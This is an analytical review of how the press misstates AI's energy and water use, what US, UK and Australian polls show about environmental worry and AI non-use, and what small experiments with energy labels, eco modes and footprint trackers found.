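But models kept growing after 2019. Google reports emissions of about 1,250 tonnes from training its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3. These are 4 and 40 times the five-car figure. That figure, which once badly overstated the emissions from training a typical model, is now too low for a large one. Writers who repeat it as a cautious overestimate may therefore be giving an underestimate.

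When a figure is repeated without its range, the omission is harder to notice than a missing unit. Online Journalism Blog tells reporters that a five-second AI video uses 42,000 times as much energy as a text query, enough to run a microwave for over an hour. The same guide gives a range of 114 to 6,706 joules for text prompts, depending on the size of the model. If an hour of microwaving takes about 1 kWh, the video uses about 32,000 times as much energy as a prompt to the smallest model, but only about 540 times as much as a prompt to the largest. The 42,000 figure is therefore roughly right only when the comparison is with a very small model.

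### Errors that make AI look cleaner

The data researcher Hannah Ritchie, who later stopped worrying about individual chatbot use, made two errors in opposite directions within a few sentences of *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?* The article repeated that an AI search probably takes ten times as much energy as an ordinary one, then stated that Google's annual electricity demand would rise from 18 to 29 TWh if every search used a language model.

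In de Vries's commentary, the 29 TWh is for AI alone. Adding the 18 TWh that Google already used, minus the small share that went to AI, gives a total of about 45 TWh. Ritchie had read the 29 TWh as Google's total, which cut the increase by more than half. Ritchie has since revised the first figure and uses about 0.3 Wh for a typical text query in *How much electricity does AI consume?*

Companies' favourable figures also spread without the calculations behind them. Luccioni and colleagues examine the claim that AI can cut global emissions by up to 10 per cent. It comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group, which gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. The firm repeated the claim in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. The reports base the range on the firm's experience with clients but don't show how savings in individual projects add up to a share of the world's emissions.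 News outlets and at least one research paper repeated the claim. People who repeat it tend to drop the lower end of the range, whereas those who repeat the water figure tend to drop the larger number of responses.

More recently, in June 2026, the summary of CBS News' *How much water does AI really use?* (2026) read: "Google says a typical AI query uses five drops of water." CBS was right to attribute the number to Google, but the number covers only the cooling water for the median text prompt to Gemini. "A typical AI query" could also be a coding task, a request for a video or a question to another company's chatbot. In November, Mukherjee partly addressed this by including power-station water, which Google's number leaves out, in the summary of the TechRadar article.

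### Two stories from one week

Two days before the CBS report, the Associated Press published a story with the opposite emphasis. The story, which ABC News carried as *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026), begins by stating that every online query increases people's environmental footprint, and it advises readers to use AI less. Kaveh Madani of the United Nations University told the agency, "The cleanest form of AI use is no use." Luccioni suggested opening a cookbook instead of asking a chatbot for a cookie recipe.

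The numbers in the AP story are reasonable. It compares a text response to running an efficient light bulb for two and a half minutes. For a 10-watt bulb, that is 0.42 Wh, which matches the United Nations University report and is close to other recent estimates. But the story also notes that ChatGPT alone answers 2.5 billion times a day, and that data centres used 448 TWh last year. At 0.42 Wh each, the ChatGPT answers use about 0.4 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the data centre total. Readers who don't do the multiplication could easily think that recipes and shopping lists are a major reason for data centres' electricity use.

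The story's own figures support different advice. Generating a complex video uses as much electricity as running the same bulb for 42 hours, or about as much as a thousand text responses, so skipping one saves as much as giving up chatbot recipes for years. Luccioni's argument doesn't depend on these figures, because she is concerned with habits and with technology companies adding AI to products that worked without it. But the headline offers ways to counter AI's energy and water use, and most of the advice covers the uses that contribute least to it.

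AP and CBS also gave very different impressions of how much water AI uses. AP's figure for generating a video is a gallon, about 15,000 times the five drops CBS reported. AP gives no water figure for a text response, but applying the video's ratio of water to electricity would put it at about 4 mL, or about 75 drops. Both stories can be accurate about what they measure.

The table compares five of the claims in this section with their original sources.

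| Claim as published | What the original figure covered | Error | Published by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a litre of water per GPT-3 response | 10 to 50 responses | 10 to 50 times too high | Klesel and Messer |
| A bottle of cooling water per simple query | One email; cooling and power stations | About 7 times too high, even if the Post's total was right | Marketplace |
| A data centre using over 1,000 times a district's water | Residents' use in cubic metres, not litres | About 1,000 times too high | Hao (since corrected) |
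| Google's electricity use rising from 18 to 29 TWh | 29 TWh for AI alone | Increase less than half what it should be | Ritchie |
| Five drops per typical AI query | Median Gemini text prompt; cooling only | About 4 times too low with power stations; far more for video | CBS News |

### How common the errors are

A handful of examples can't show how often the press gets these figures wrong. Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and classified 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025:

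- 53 gave 3 Wh per query or claimed that ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a Google search
- 22 gave other precise figures for a query, often as a comparison with households or light bulbs
- 11 gave only global figures for data centres
- 8 covered other topics, such as the efficiency of the Chinese model DeepSeek
- 5 called for caution or more transparency

Nine of the articles also repeated the claim about five cars. The researchers conclude that three quarters of the coverage reported an energy estimate without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source.

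The sample suits the researchers' question, but a Google News search for those words mostly returns articles that give a number, so the share would be lower in coverage of AI and the environment as a whole. One author classified the articles, and the paper doesn't report whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The researchers also suspect that many of the 22 other figures derive from the same 3 Wh, but they did not confirm this for each article.

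Epoch AI published its lower estimate only two months before the search. An article from early 2024 that gave 2.9 Wh was using the best-known figure available, and it would be harsh to call that misinformation. The coverage deserves more criticism for leaving out the uncertainty. The true figure was unknown in 2024, and a careful reporter could have said so without having a better number, but only 5 articles in 100 did.

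Luccioni and colleagues blame the errors on companies' failure to publish their own figures. This explains the 3 Wh figure well, because OpenAI had published nothing that de Vries or anyone else could have used instead. It explains the bottle-of-water claim less well, because Altman and Google both released water figures in the summer of 2025 and the bottle was still in headlines more than a year later. Disclosure gives careful writers better figures to cite, but the old ones remain in the articles that other writers consult.

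The count covers only claims about electricity in news articles. It doesn't measure how often the press repeated the water-bottle claim, or how far any of these claims spread on TikTok, YouTube or other social media. A single popular video might reach more people than most of the 100 articles combined.

### Did the coverage change what people believe?

The coverage clearly influenced people who write about AI. Ritchie repeated the ratio, and Klesel and Messer used a garbled version of the bottle figure as background for an experiment. Their mistakes show that such figures can pass as common knowledge even among educated people with a professional interest in the numbers, but they don't show what the wider public believes.

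There are counts of articles, but no good evidence linking them to what the public believes. Worry about AI's environmental cost rose over the same years as the coverage, but so did the number of data centres. The IEA points out that data centres have become a focus for anger about electricity prices, and that people also worry about what AI will do to jobs and the economy. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up can dislike a nearby data centre without having seen a figure for a single query. Editors may also run more stories about water because their audience is already worried about it, in which case belief would be driving the coverage.

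Experiments with energy labels and trackers, such as those by Klesel and Messer and the *GPTFootprint* team, don't establish how news coverage affects opinion either. Participants see a number while they are using or choosing a chatbot. People come across a news story while doing something else, and may remember only that AI is bad for the environment. If so, replacing 3 Wh with 0.3 Wh in later articles might not change their opinion.

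A survey could test whether the unusual figures for AI's water and energy use have reached the public. It could ask people for an estimate without suggesting any answers, then count how many say "a bottle", "a few drops" or "ten times a Google search". Few people would guess half a litre of water per email unless they had heard it somewhere, so if many gave answers like these, the claims must have reached them, directly or through someone else. Running the survey before and after a widely reported new figure would help to show whether people update their estimates. To learn whether the estimates affect concern, researchers would have to show different articles to randomly chosen groups and question them again weeks later.

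## Public concern and the reasons people give for avoiding AI

Polls so far measure worry about AI's environmental impact rather than belief in any particular estimate of it. In the US, that worry rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, and chatbot use grew over roughly the same period. Among people who don't use AI, the share who give the environment as a reason ranges from about 7 to 62 per cent across surveys, partly because researchers ask the question in such different ways. Few people seem to avoid AI altogether because of its environmental impact. More may use it less for that reason, but researchers have hardly asked about this.

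### A sharp rise in one year

The clearest trend comes from two polls by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and the AP-NORC Center. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of 3,424 US adults polled in July 2026 were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent in September 2025. The share who thought AI would hurt the environment more than help it rose from 33 to 47 per cent. The 2026 poll's margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, so changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

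Concern rose most steeply among adults under 30, from 38 to 60 per cent. A year earlier they had been about as concerned as everyone else, and now they are the most concerned age group. But they make up only about a fifth of US adults, so they account for about 4 points of the 12-point overall rise. Concern among older adults must have risen by 9 or 10 points.

The increase was also partisan. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* that about two-thirds of Democrats are now highly concerned, up from about half in 2025. About half of independents and 4 in 10 Republicans now are. According to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was only 13 points in 2025, and they agreed more about AI than about any other industry in the poll. The 13-point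 gap implies that Republican concern was in the high thirties that year, so it has hardly changed, while the gap has roughly doubled.

Americans worry more about AI than about meat production or air travel, although livestock and aviation each currently emit many times as much greenhouse gas as AI. EPIC (2025) found that 29 per cent were highly concerned about meat production and 23 per cent about air travel. A year later, EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) put both at about 3 in 10 and found that concern had risen significantly only for AI. People may be reacting to how fast AI is growing or to a data centre near their home, so the ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, but the poll is a poor guide to how much environmental harm they think a query does.

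A separate survey found nearly the same level of pessimism. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,320 US adults in June and July, 48 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on environmental protection over the next ten years and 15 per cent expected a positive one.

### Evidence from other countries

Figures from outside the United States are scarcer and harder to compare. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026), a study of the gender gap in AI use, reports that 426 of 4,927 people (9 per cent) in a 2024 UK government survey saw climate impact as a risk of AI. This doesn't show that British people care less than Americans, because the American pollsters asked how concerned people were, while the British figure counts those who identified a particular risk. The British survey is also about two years older.

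The ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) describes online focus groups run by researchers at the University of New South Wales. The participants used AI for work and leisure, and most had heard about its electricity and water use from the news or social media. But they saw these effects as distant, and few had connected them with their own use. Many had never thought about the physical equipment behind a chatbot. One said, "I always think of it as a tiny thing in your phone".

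The researchers found that people tended to remember vivid comparisons, such as the claim that one prompt is enough to kill a tree, or that generating one sentence is like pouring five litres of water down the drain. Five litres is about 5,000 times the water used for an ordinary text query, and ten times the Washington Post's figure of one bottle per email. Focus groups can't show how many Australians believe such claims, but they suggest that exaggerations have reached ordinary users as well as writers. The centre wants communication about AI to make its impacts more visible and relatable, but its own examples show that relatable comparisons can be very wrong.

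The researchers also showed participants images of server farms and electronic waste dumps. In the discussion that followed, several participants said they were reconsidering how often they used AI for trivial tasks. They were speaking to the researchers who had just shown them the images, so it's unclear whether they later used AI less.

### Use grew as well

The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The actual rise was probably larger, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes those who tried one once and gave up, while in 2026 it reported how many "ever use" one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use increased,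 even as opinions of AI worsened.

The rise in chatbot use doesn't rule out an effect of environmental concern. If concern had kept 3 adults in 100 away from chatbots, use would have been 52 per cent without it rather than 49, and nobody could tell this from the published figures.

The table below compares age groups. The first column of figures comes from the Annenberg survey and the other two come from Pew.

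| Age | Expect AI to harm the environment | Use chatbots | Use chatbots daily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 67% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 53% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 23% | 7% |

The youngest adults are the most concerned and also the most likely to use a chatbot, although people aged 30 to 49 are about as likely to use one every day. This is the opposite of what one might expect if worry strongly deterred use, but young adults differ from older ones in many other ways. For instance, 66 per cent of young adults have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Hearing more about AI could easily make someone more likely both to try it and to know about its water use.

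There are two small hints that AI use among young people may have stopped growing. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the youngest in the year to February 2026. In the Annenberg survey, the share of under-30s who used AI almost every day fell from 25 per cent in the spring to 14 per cent in the summer. Environmental concern might have contributed, but there are more ordinary explanations. With 61 per cent of young adults already using ChatGPT, there is less room for growth, and many students have no coursework in July. The summer result also comes from only 213 young people.

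The Annenberg survey is more useful because the same people answered questions about both their use of AI and their expectations of it. Among those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 per cent expected it to harm the environment, compared with 47 per cent of light users and 46 per cent of heavy users. Only 253 people were non-users, so the 8-point difference between them and heavy users could be due to chance. The groups differed more on education, which 49 per cent of non-users and 31 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm.

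However, the 8-point gap in concern between non-users and heavy users may understate the real difference. More non-users than heavy users were unsure how AI would affect the environment (21 against 12 per cent), and excluding unsure respondents widens the gap to 16 points. Non-users are also older on average, and older people worry less about this, so the gap would probably be wider between users and non-users of the same age. Concern and non-use therefore probably go together to some extent, but nearly half of heavy users, who use AI many times a month, also expect it to harm the environment.

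### Asking non-users why

Three surveys have asked Americans directly why they don't use AI, and their results for the environment look impossible to reconcile.

| Survey | Question format | Environment | Most common reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, 2026 | Rate each of five reasons as major, minor or not a reason | Not offered | Not interested (83%) |
| Verasight, 2025 | Select main reasons from a list of eight | 12% | Don't need it (53%) |
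| Kaye, 2026 | Explain in their own words | About 7% | No use for it |
| Kaye, 2026 | Tick all that apply from a list of 25 | 62% | Environment (62%) |

The Pew survey in *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had the best sample but no question about the environment. The reasons non-users could give were lack of interest, privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how to use a chatbot, and fear of what others would think. Because environmental concern wasn't listed, the results can't show that few people avoid chatbots for that reason. Most non-users did have other reasons, with lack of interest a major reason for 60 per cent and privacy for 54 per cent. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using chatbots in the next year.

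In *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, by the survey company Verasight, 12 per cent of 517 non-users chose the environment from a list of reasons for not using AI. It ranked sixth, behind not needing AI, distrust, privacy, effects on society and not knowing how to use it. Only cost and "other" ranked lower.

*Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) reports a survey by the company Inflection AI of about 100 adults who hadn't used a chatbot in the past week. They first explained why in their own words. By far the most common answer was that they had no use for one, and about 7 per cent mentioned the environment. But when the same people then ticked reasons from a list of 25, choosing 6.2 on average, the environment was the most common, at 62 per cent.

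The length of the list may help explain the difference between 12 and 62 per cent, since people who see more options tick more of them, but it doesn't explain why the environment moved to the top. Verasight's percentages add up to 191, so its respondents chose about 1.9 of the eight options on average. That is roughly a quarter of the list, about the same share as in Inflection's survey. The environment got half as many ticks as the average option on Verasight's list, and two and a half times as many as the average option on Inflection's.

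Some of the difference may arise because Verasight asked for "main" reasons, which encourages people to leave out minor ones. Concern also rose between the two surveys, but the 12-point rise in the AP-NORC polls is far too small to explain a 50-point gap. The two groups of non-users also differed, as about one in ten of Inflection's respondents said they used chatbots occasionally but had not done so that week. Inflection's sample was so small that the 62 per cent could be off by about 10 points either way, but the gap would still be large.

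The formats also measure different things. An open question captures what comes to mind first, so it misses reasons that people hold but don't think to mention. A checklist shows which reasons people agree with once they see them listed. Pew asks people to rate the importance of each reason separately, so its format would be the best of the three for this purpose if it included the environment.

The answers to these questions don't show whether a person would use AI if the reason they gave went away. Someone with no use for a chatbot might also dislike the amount of water it takes. She could truthfully give both reasons, but she still wouldn't need a chatbot that used no water. If Verasight's 12 per cent applied to the 51 per cent of adults who don't use chatbots, about 6 adults in 100 would give the environment as a main reason. Probably far fewer would use chatbots if they didn't have that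 concern, since many would have other reasons too.

### Does the environment stand in for distrust?

Kaye's more specific explanation for the jump from 7 to 62 per cent is that the environmental worry is sincere, but is also the most respectable way to express a vaguer dislike of AI and the companies that build it. "I don't like where this is going" is hard to fit into a survey box, so people tick the environment instead.

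The idea is plausible and fits some wider evidence. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten Americans lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to lack this confidence (65 per cent compared with 53 per cent), although there was no meaningful difference two years earlier. Democrats' concern about AI's environmental impact also grew faster than Republicans' in the past year, so distrust and environmental worry may well be growing among the same people.

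But Inflection's survey is weak evidence for Kaye's interpretation. Distrust of AI companies was near the top of the list, so people who felt it could tick it without having to choose a more respectable reason instead. As with the environment, half of respondents ticked privacy but almost nobody raised it unprompted, which suggests a general difference between open questions and checklists. The open question also asked people whether the previous week had been an exception, a deliberate choice or just something they hadn't tried, which invites a practical answer like "I didn't need it". Inflection also competes with the large companies that Kaye thinks people distrust, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the survey.

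The Annenberg results suggest that concern about AI's environmental effects is more specific than general distrust of AI. Adults under 30 are gloomier than those over 65 about every effect of AI in the summer survey, but the gap is 32 points for the environment, 19 for jobs and only 8 for privacy. Democrats and Republicans also differ more on the environment than on any of the other topics. If people were citing the environment only to express distrust of AI, the age and party gaps should be closer to those on the other topics.

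Most likely, many people worry about AI's environmental impact specifically, and people who already distrust AI are more willing to believe that impact is large. General concern for the environment alone doesn't explain the worry about AI, because concern about the other industries in the EPIC polls did not rise significantly. Inflection could test Kaye's idea by checking its existing data to see whether respondents who ticked the environment were unusually likely to tick distrust of the companies as well.

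### Climate worry and the gender gap in Britain

Stephany and Duszynski ask whether concern about AI's risks helps explain why men use generative AI more than women. They combined the 2023 and 2024 waves of the UK survey, with 9,172 respondents in total. Of these, 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The researchers conclude that women who worry about AI's effects on society, including the environment, are less likely to use it often, and that the gender gap is wider among people with such worries.

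The figures in their appendix don't support the first part of that conclusion as it applies to the environment. In 2024, 17.5 per cent of all respondents were frequent personal users of AI, compared with 23.1 per cent of those who saw climate impact as a risk of AI. Women in this group were more likely to be frequent personal users than women overall (18.7 against 14.7 per cent), as were men (27.8 against 20.4 per cent). The same was true at work. The 4-point difference among women could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that concern about the climate reduces their use.

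The gender gap in personal use widens from 5.7 points in the whole sample to 9.1 among people who saw a climate risk. Both women and men in this group had higher use than in the whole sample, but the difference was larger for men. The group has only about 200 women and 220 men, so a gap of 9 points could by chance have been anywhere from about 1 to 17. The conclusion is better supported for some other worries. Only about 12 per cent of women who saw a risk to jobs or to data privacy were frequent users, which is below the average for women.

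People who see a climate risk in AI may use it more because they know more about it. In the same survey, 38.5 per cent of those who said they could explain AI in detail were frequent users.

Stephany and Duszynski then combined worries about mental health, climate, privacy and jobs into a single index. They used this index, along with digital skills, education and occupation, to predict who would use AI frequently. They fitted separate random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, for women and men in three age groups. The index was the second most important predictor for young women but the fifth for young men. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

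These importance scores show how much a predictor improves the prediction, but not whether it is linked to more or less AI use. The index could be important because worried women use AI less, because they use it more, or because some of the four worries are linked to more use and others to less. The appendix suggests the last explanation, at least for climate and jobs.

A further analysis paired people from the 2023 survey with people from 2024, matching them on age, gender, education and occupation. Among young women, AI use was higher in 2024 in 34 per cent of the pairs where the later woman was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, compared with 14 per cent of the other pairs. Optimism about AI's effect on society is much broader than environmental concern, so this is little evidence of how climate concerns in particular affect AI use.

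The design also can't show causation, as Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge. The two women in each pair are different people, so the data don't track whether a woman who changed her mind then changed her habits. The more optimistic woman might have a job that gives her good experiences with AI, and age and education wouldn't account for that. Using AI could also make people more optimistic, which would produce the same pattern.

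Surveys that re-interview the same people can address some of these problems. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026 but asked about the environment only in the summer. If it repeats the question, it could check whether people whose worry grows go on to use AI less than similar people whose worry doesn't. Something else might still explain the change, so randomised experiments are better evidence.

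### Why worried people keep using AI

In *Quantifying and Closing the AI Sustainability Awareness Gap at HBS*, students at Harvard Business School surveyed their classmates about AI and received 60 valid responses. Forty-five per cent of respondents said they worried about AI's environmental impact, but respondents ranked it last among eight criteria for choosing an AI tool.

Environmental impact could still have some influence on students' choices even though it ranked last of eight criteria. The question was about which tool to choose, so the answers don't show whether worry affects how often students use one. Even students who care a great deal would struggle to find the greenest chatbot, because companies publish few comparable figures.

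In the same survey, the researchers sorted respondents into four types. They described 27 per cent as "eco-anxious minimizers", who use AI less, feel guilty about it and take steps to reduce its impact. Another 16 per cent used AI heavily but also took such steps. The other two types showed little concern, and one of them used AI heavily. The minimizers are only about 16 people, and a single survey can't confirm that guilt keeps their use down. But surveys of non-users leave out people like them, so Pew, Verasight and Inflection could all have measured stated reasons for non-use perfectly and still missed most of the effect of concern on how much people use AI.

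Rai, Bhandari and Al-Absi (2026), in *Environmental Awareness and Perceived Responsibility Regarding Generative AI*, found that students at Kyungdong University Global in South Korea who use generative AI frequently are more aware of its environmental impact but find it hard to stop. Laachach and Sadiku-Dushi, by contrast, reported that people who are more aware use it less intensively. Both findings could be right. Awareness might discourage some uses, while heavy use gives people more reason to learn about the impact, and the balance could differ between groups.

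Studies of green products have repeatedly found that people who care about the environment don't necessarily buy the greener option. The theory of planned behaviour offers an explanation. It holds that people's intentions depend on their own attitude, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they feel they have. If the theory applies to AI, a student worried about AI's environmental cost may keep using a chatbot because classmates expect it, or because giving it up feels too risky. *Towards Sustainable AI*, by Pohlmann, Boomgaarden and colleagues, describes a planned representative German survey based on this theory. The survey will ask about intentions, so it won't show whether people act on them.

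Students' accounts show both kinds of pressure. One of the Harvard students sometimes reads an AI summary of a case instead of preparing it in full, and says this has become normal there. Gedeon Kebede, a 21-year-old computer science student in Ohio, told the Associated Press that he worries about the water AI data centres take from farmers. He also feels pressured to use AI to compete for future jobs.

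For people in Kebede's position, environmental concern is more likely to affect uses they can easily give up, such as making pictures for fun, than uses that matter for a degree or a job. Pew already asks Americans whether they use chatbots for work, entertainment or making images. Adding a question about environmental concern to the same survey would show whether worried people make fewer pictures than others their age while using AI as much at work.

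## Experiments that show users the cost of their queries

Randomised experiments can show whether learning about AI's energy use changes what people do, which surveys can't. The few experiments so far suggest that an energy label can change which model people choose, at least in a short test with little at stake. There is much less evidence that seeing AI's energy use makes people use it less. Messages about AI's energy use change attitudes and stated plans, but it isn't known whether people act on those plans.

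### Choosing a lighter model

Klesel and Messer found the biggest effect, in an experiment with 365 British workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to plan a week's holiday for two on £2,000 with the help of a chatbot. They first chose between two models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. About half of the participants saw only the stars. The rest also saw an energy grade from A to G, like the ones on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model.

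Without the grades, 4.7 per cent of people (9 of 192) chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3 per cent (68 of 173) with them. The share rose about eightfold. Klesel and Messer describe this as a more than twelvefold rise in the odds, which are the number of people who chose the model divided by the number who didn't.

The paper reports a chi-square of 269.63, but its published counts give about 65.5. Chi-square measures how far the results differ from what would be expected if the grades made no difference. Chance would almost never produce even the lower figure, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

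The effect is so large partly because the control group had no reason to choose the three-star model, which looked worse and had no stated advantage. Chatbot users today are in much the same position, since chatbots rarely show how much energy each model uses.

The grades had more effect on people who said they felt responsible for saving energy. However, participants answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so picking the greener model may have led some of them to say they felt more responsible.

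A second randomised experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, Starke, Dauth and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students and young adults in Germany and Sweden, to choose between hypothetical ways of answering a prompt. The options differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. One group also saw a healthy, drooping or dead plant under each option, depending on its impact. The plants raised the share of low-impact choices from 17.8 to 23.8 per cent.

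Both groups already had a description of each option's environmental impact, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a picture. Klesel and Messer tested the effect of giving people any information about energy use. This probably explains much of the difference between the gains of 6 and 35 percentage points.

Even the 6 points are uncertain. The 93 participants made nine choices each, 837 in total, and one person's choices are likely to resemble each other. The paper mentions no adjustment for this, so its evidence is probably weaker than its significance tests suggest.

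Starke and colleagues also conclude that people like to compromise, because participants chose an option with a moderate impact 69 per cent of the time. But five of the nine options had a moderate impact, so participants choosing at random would have picked one 56 per cent of the time. Three of the nine had a low impact, and participants chose these less often than expected by chance (21 per cent of the time rather than 33), probably because all three were either slow or low in quality.

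Fewer people want an energy-efficient chatbot if it performs worse. In the survey of 77 chatbot users in *From Perception to Action*, 68.8 per cent favoured an energy-efficient mode, but only 39.0 per cent would choose one with worse performance.

The researchers then built a chatbot with three modes, and 11 people from their own networks used it for five days. The top mode ran GPT-4o, the middle one GPT-4o mini and the lightest GPT-4.1 nano. The chatbot estimated each prompt's energy use in familiar units, such as phone charges, both before and after the user sent it. Participants used the lightest mode for 155 of their 278 prompts, and ten of the 11 said they chose it when they didn't need high accuracy.

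By the study's estimate, these choices cut energy use by 47 per cent, from 309 to 165 Wh. That assumes participants would otherwise have used GPT-4o for every prompt, which can't be checked without a control group. If they would otherwise have used the middle mode for every prompt, the total would have been about 42 Wh by the study's formula, and their choices would have raised energy use about fourfold.

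A quarter of the prompts went to the top mode, and these used 89 per cent of the energy. Participants seem to have kept the strongest model for work that mattered to them, which is sensible but limits how much energy a mode switch can save. Even the claimed saving is only 13 Wh per person over the five days, about one phone charge.

In *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*, Zhang and Long (2026) estimate how much energy people could save by choosing lighter tools. They sorted 10,000 public chatbot conversations by the lightest tool that would probably have been good enough. About 6 per cent needed no language model, and another 35 per cent needed only a small one. Matching the tool to the task would save about 10 per cent of the energy if a standard large model would otherwise handle everything, but 76 per cent if a reasoning model would. The figures are provisional because people have not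 yet checked how the conversations were sorted.

Their draft also states that an experiment moved people towards lighter tools. It gives no sample size or effect size and in places calls the results "expected", so the draft isn't yet evidence of an effect. The experiment also recommended a tool for each task, so even with full results it would be hard to tell whether people responded to the energy information or took the advice.

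### Lower ratings for the same model

Klesel and Messer did not tell participants that the two models were both GPT-4o mini. Among people who saw the energy grades, those who picked the "green" model rated it lower than those who picked the other model rated theirs. Median satisfaction was 5.33 out of 7 for the "green" model and 6.00 for the other, and median ratings of accuracy and reliability were 5.00 and 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect worse answers think they got them.

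The experiment doesn't establish that a green label makes a product seem worse. The model with the B grade had only three stars, which alone could have lowered people's expectations. Participants also chose their own model, so those who chose different models may have differed from the start. Only nine people in the control group chose the three-star model, too few for a reliable comparison. To separate the effects of the stars and the grades, researchers would have to assign them at random and independently of each other.

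In practice, smaller models do tend to be weaker. If a company tells users this, they may like the small model less than the quality of its answers warrants. Starke and colleagues and *From Perception to Action* both warn that dissatisfied users might resend their prompts, which could cancel out the saving.

For ordinary questions, a small model would have to fail often before retries with a larger one cancelled out the energy savings. By Oviedo and colleagues' medians, an answer from Mixtral 8x22B takes about 15 per cent as much energy as one from Llama 3.1 405B. Someone who always tries the smaller model first, and asks the larger one only if the answer is poor, saves energy as long as the smaller model succeeds more than about 15 per cent of the time. The lower ratings are therefore a problem more because people may stop using a small model than because retries reduce the energy it saves.

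### Waiting for a greener answer

In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how long people would wait. The participants were 89 computer science undergraduates at one US university, who tried a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco modes". The eco modes processed requests in larger batches, and most used fewer chips, which lowered emissions but slowed the answers. Based on the time per token, an answer that took 10 seconds in the default mode would have taken roughly 19 seconds in mode 1 and more than 100 in mode 5.

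After using the system, students compared each eco mode with the default. About 45 per cent preferred mode 1, but fewer than 5 per cent preferred mode 5, which saved the most carbon. Average satisfaction fell from 3.64 out of 5 for mode 1 to 2.06 for mode 5.

Students who noticed the carbon savings were more likely to prefer an eco mode, and those who noticed the delay were less likely to. Stronger environmental norms made students more willing to use mode 1 but made little visible difference in the slowest modes, which hardly anyone chose. 65 per cent said they were unlikely to adopt such a system for regular use, and 22 per cent said they were likely to.

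Some of the frustration may have come from the interface. Students complained that it had no button to stop a slow answer, and a commercial chatbot would have one.

Participants in Starke and colleagues' experiment seemed more patient. They chose slow options about a third of the time and low-quality ones only 12 per cent of the time, but the slow options took only about twice as long as the fast ones, and nobody actually had to wait. Together, the two studies suggest that many people would accept an answer that takes twice as long, at least sometimes, and that very few would accept one that takes ten times as long. The plant pictures led to more low-impact choices because people accepted lower quality more often, not because they became more patient.

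Kim and colleagues estimate that mode 1 saves about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query. That can't be right for an ordinary chatbot, because it is more than 40 times Masley's estimate of a prompt's total emissions, including training. The figure is probably so high mainly because the default mode gives one request at a time the full use of four chips. Commercial services already process many requests together, so asking users to wait would save less carbon. Kim and colleagues advise treating their carbon figures with caution. The results on delay don't depend on those figures being right, although students might have been less willing to wait for a smaller saving.

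### Using AI less

The best-known test of whether people cut down on their AI use had only nine participants, all students. They used ChatGPT for a week with Graves and colleagues' GPTFootprint, a side panel that displayed their total energy and water use. After about every seven queries, a message suggested taking a break. The students rated how much they had learned at 4.1 out of 5 on average, and several felt guilty. Their concern about the environmental impact of their queries rose from 3.0 to about 3.6 out of 5.

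The nine students' total use rose by 18.6 per cent, from 113 queries in the week before the trial to 134 in the week of the trial. One student, who had some writing to do, accounted for 15 of the 21 extra queries. Without that student, the total rose from 112 to 118. Four students used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one used it the same amount. These results are not evidence that the panel increased use, and there is far too little data to rule out a modest reduction.

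The break messages had little effect. They appeared ten times, and after seven of them the student sent another query within ten minutes. Students said they needed ChatGPT for job applications or coursework, and some said their own use hardly mattered to the total.

The panel assumed that every query used 2.9 Wh of electricity and 16.9 mL of water. Both figures were widely cited when the researchers built the panel, but they are about 10 and 17 times the best recent estimates for an ordinary text query. One student said the water was "more water than I drink in a regular basis", but had sent 29 queries during the week, which at 16.9 mL each is about half a litre. The display seems to have given the student a much stronger impression of water use than even its inflated figures justified.

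At the recently estimated 0.3 Wh per query, all 134 queries used about 40 Wh. If the panel had persuaded the nine students to send half as many, they would have saved about 20 Wh in total, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two hours.

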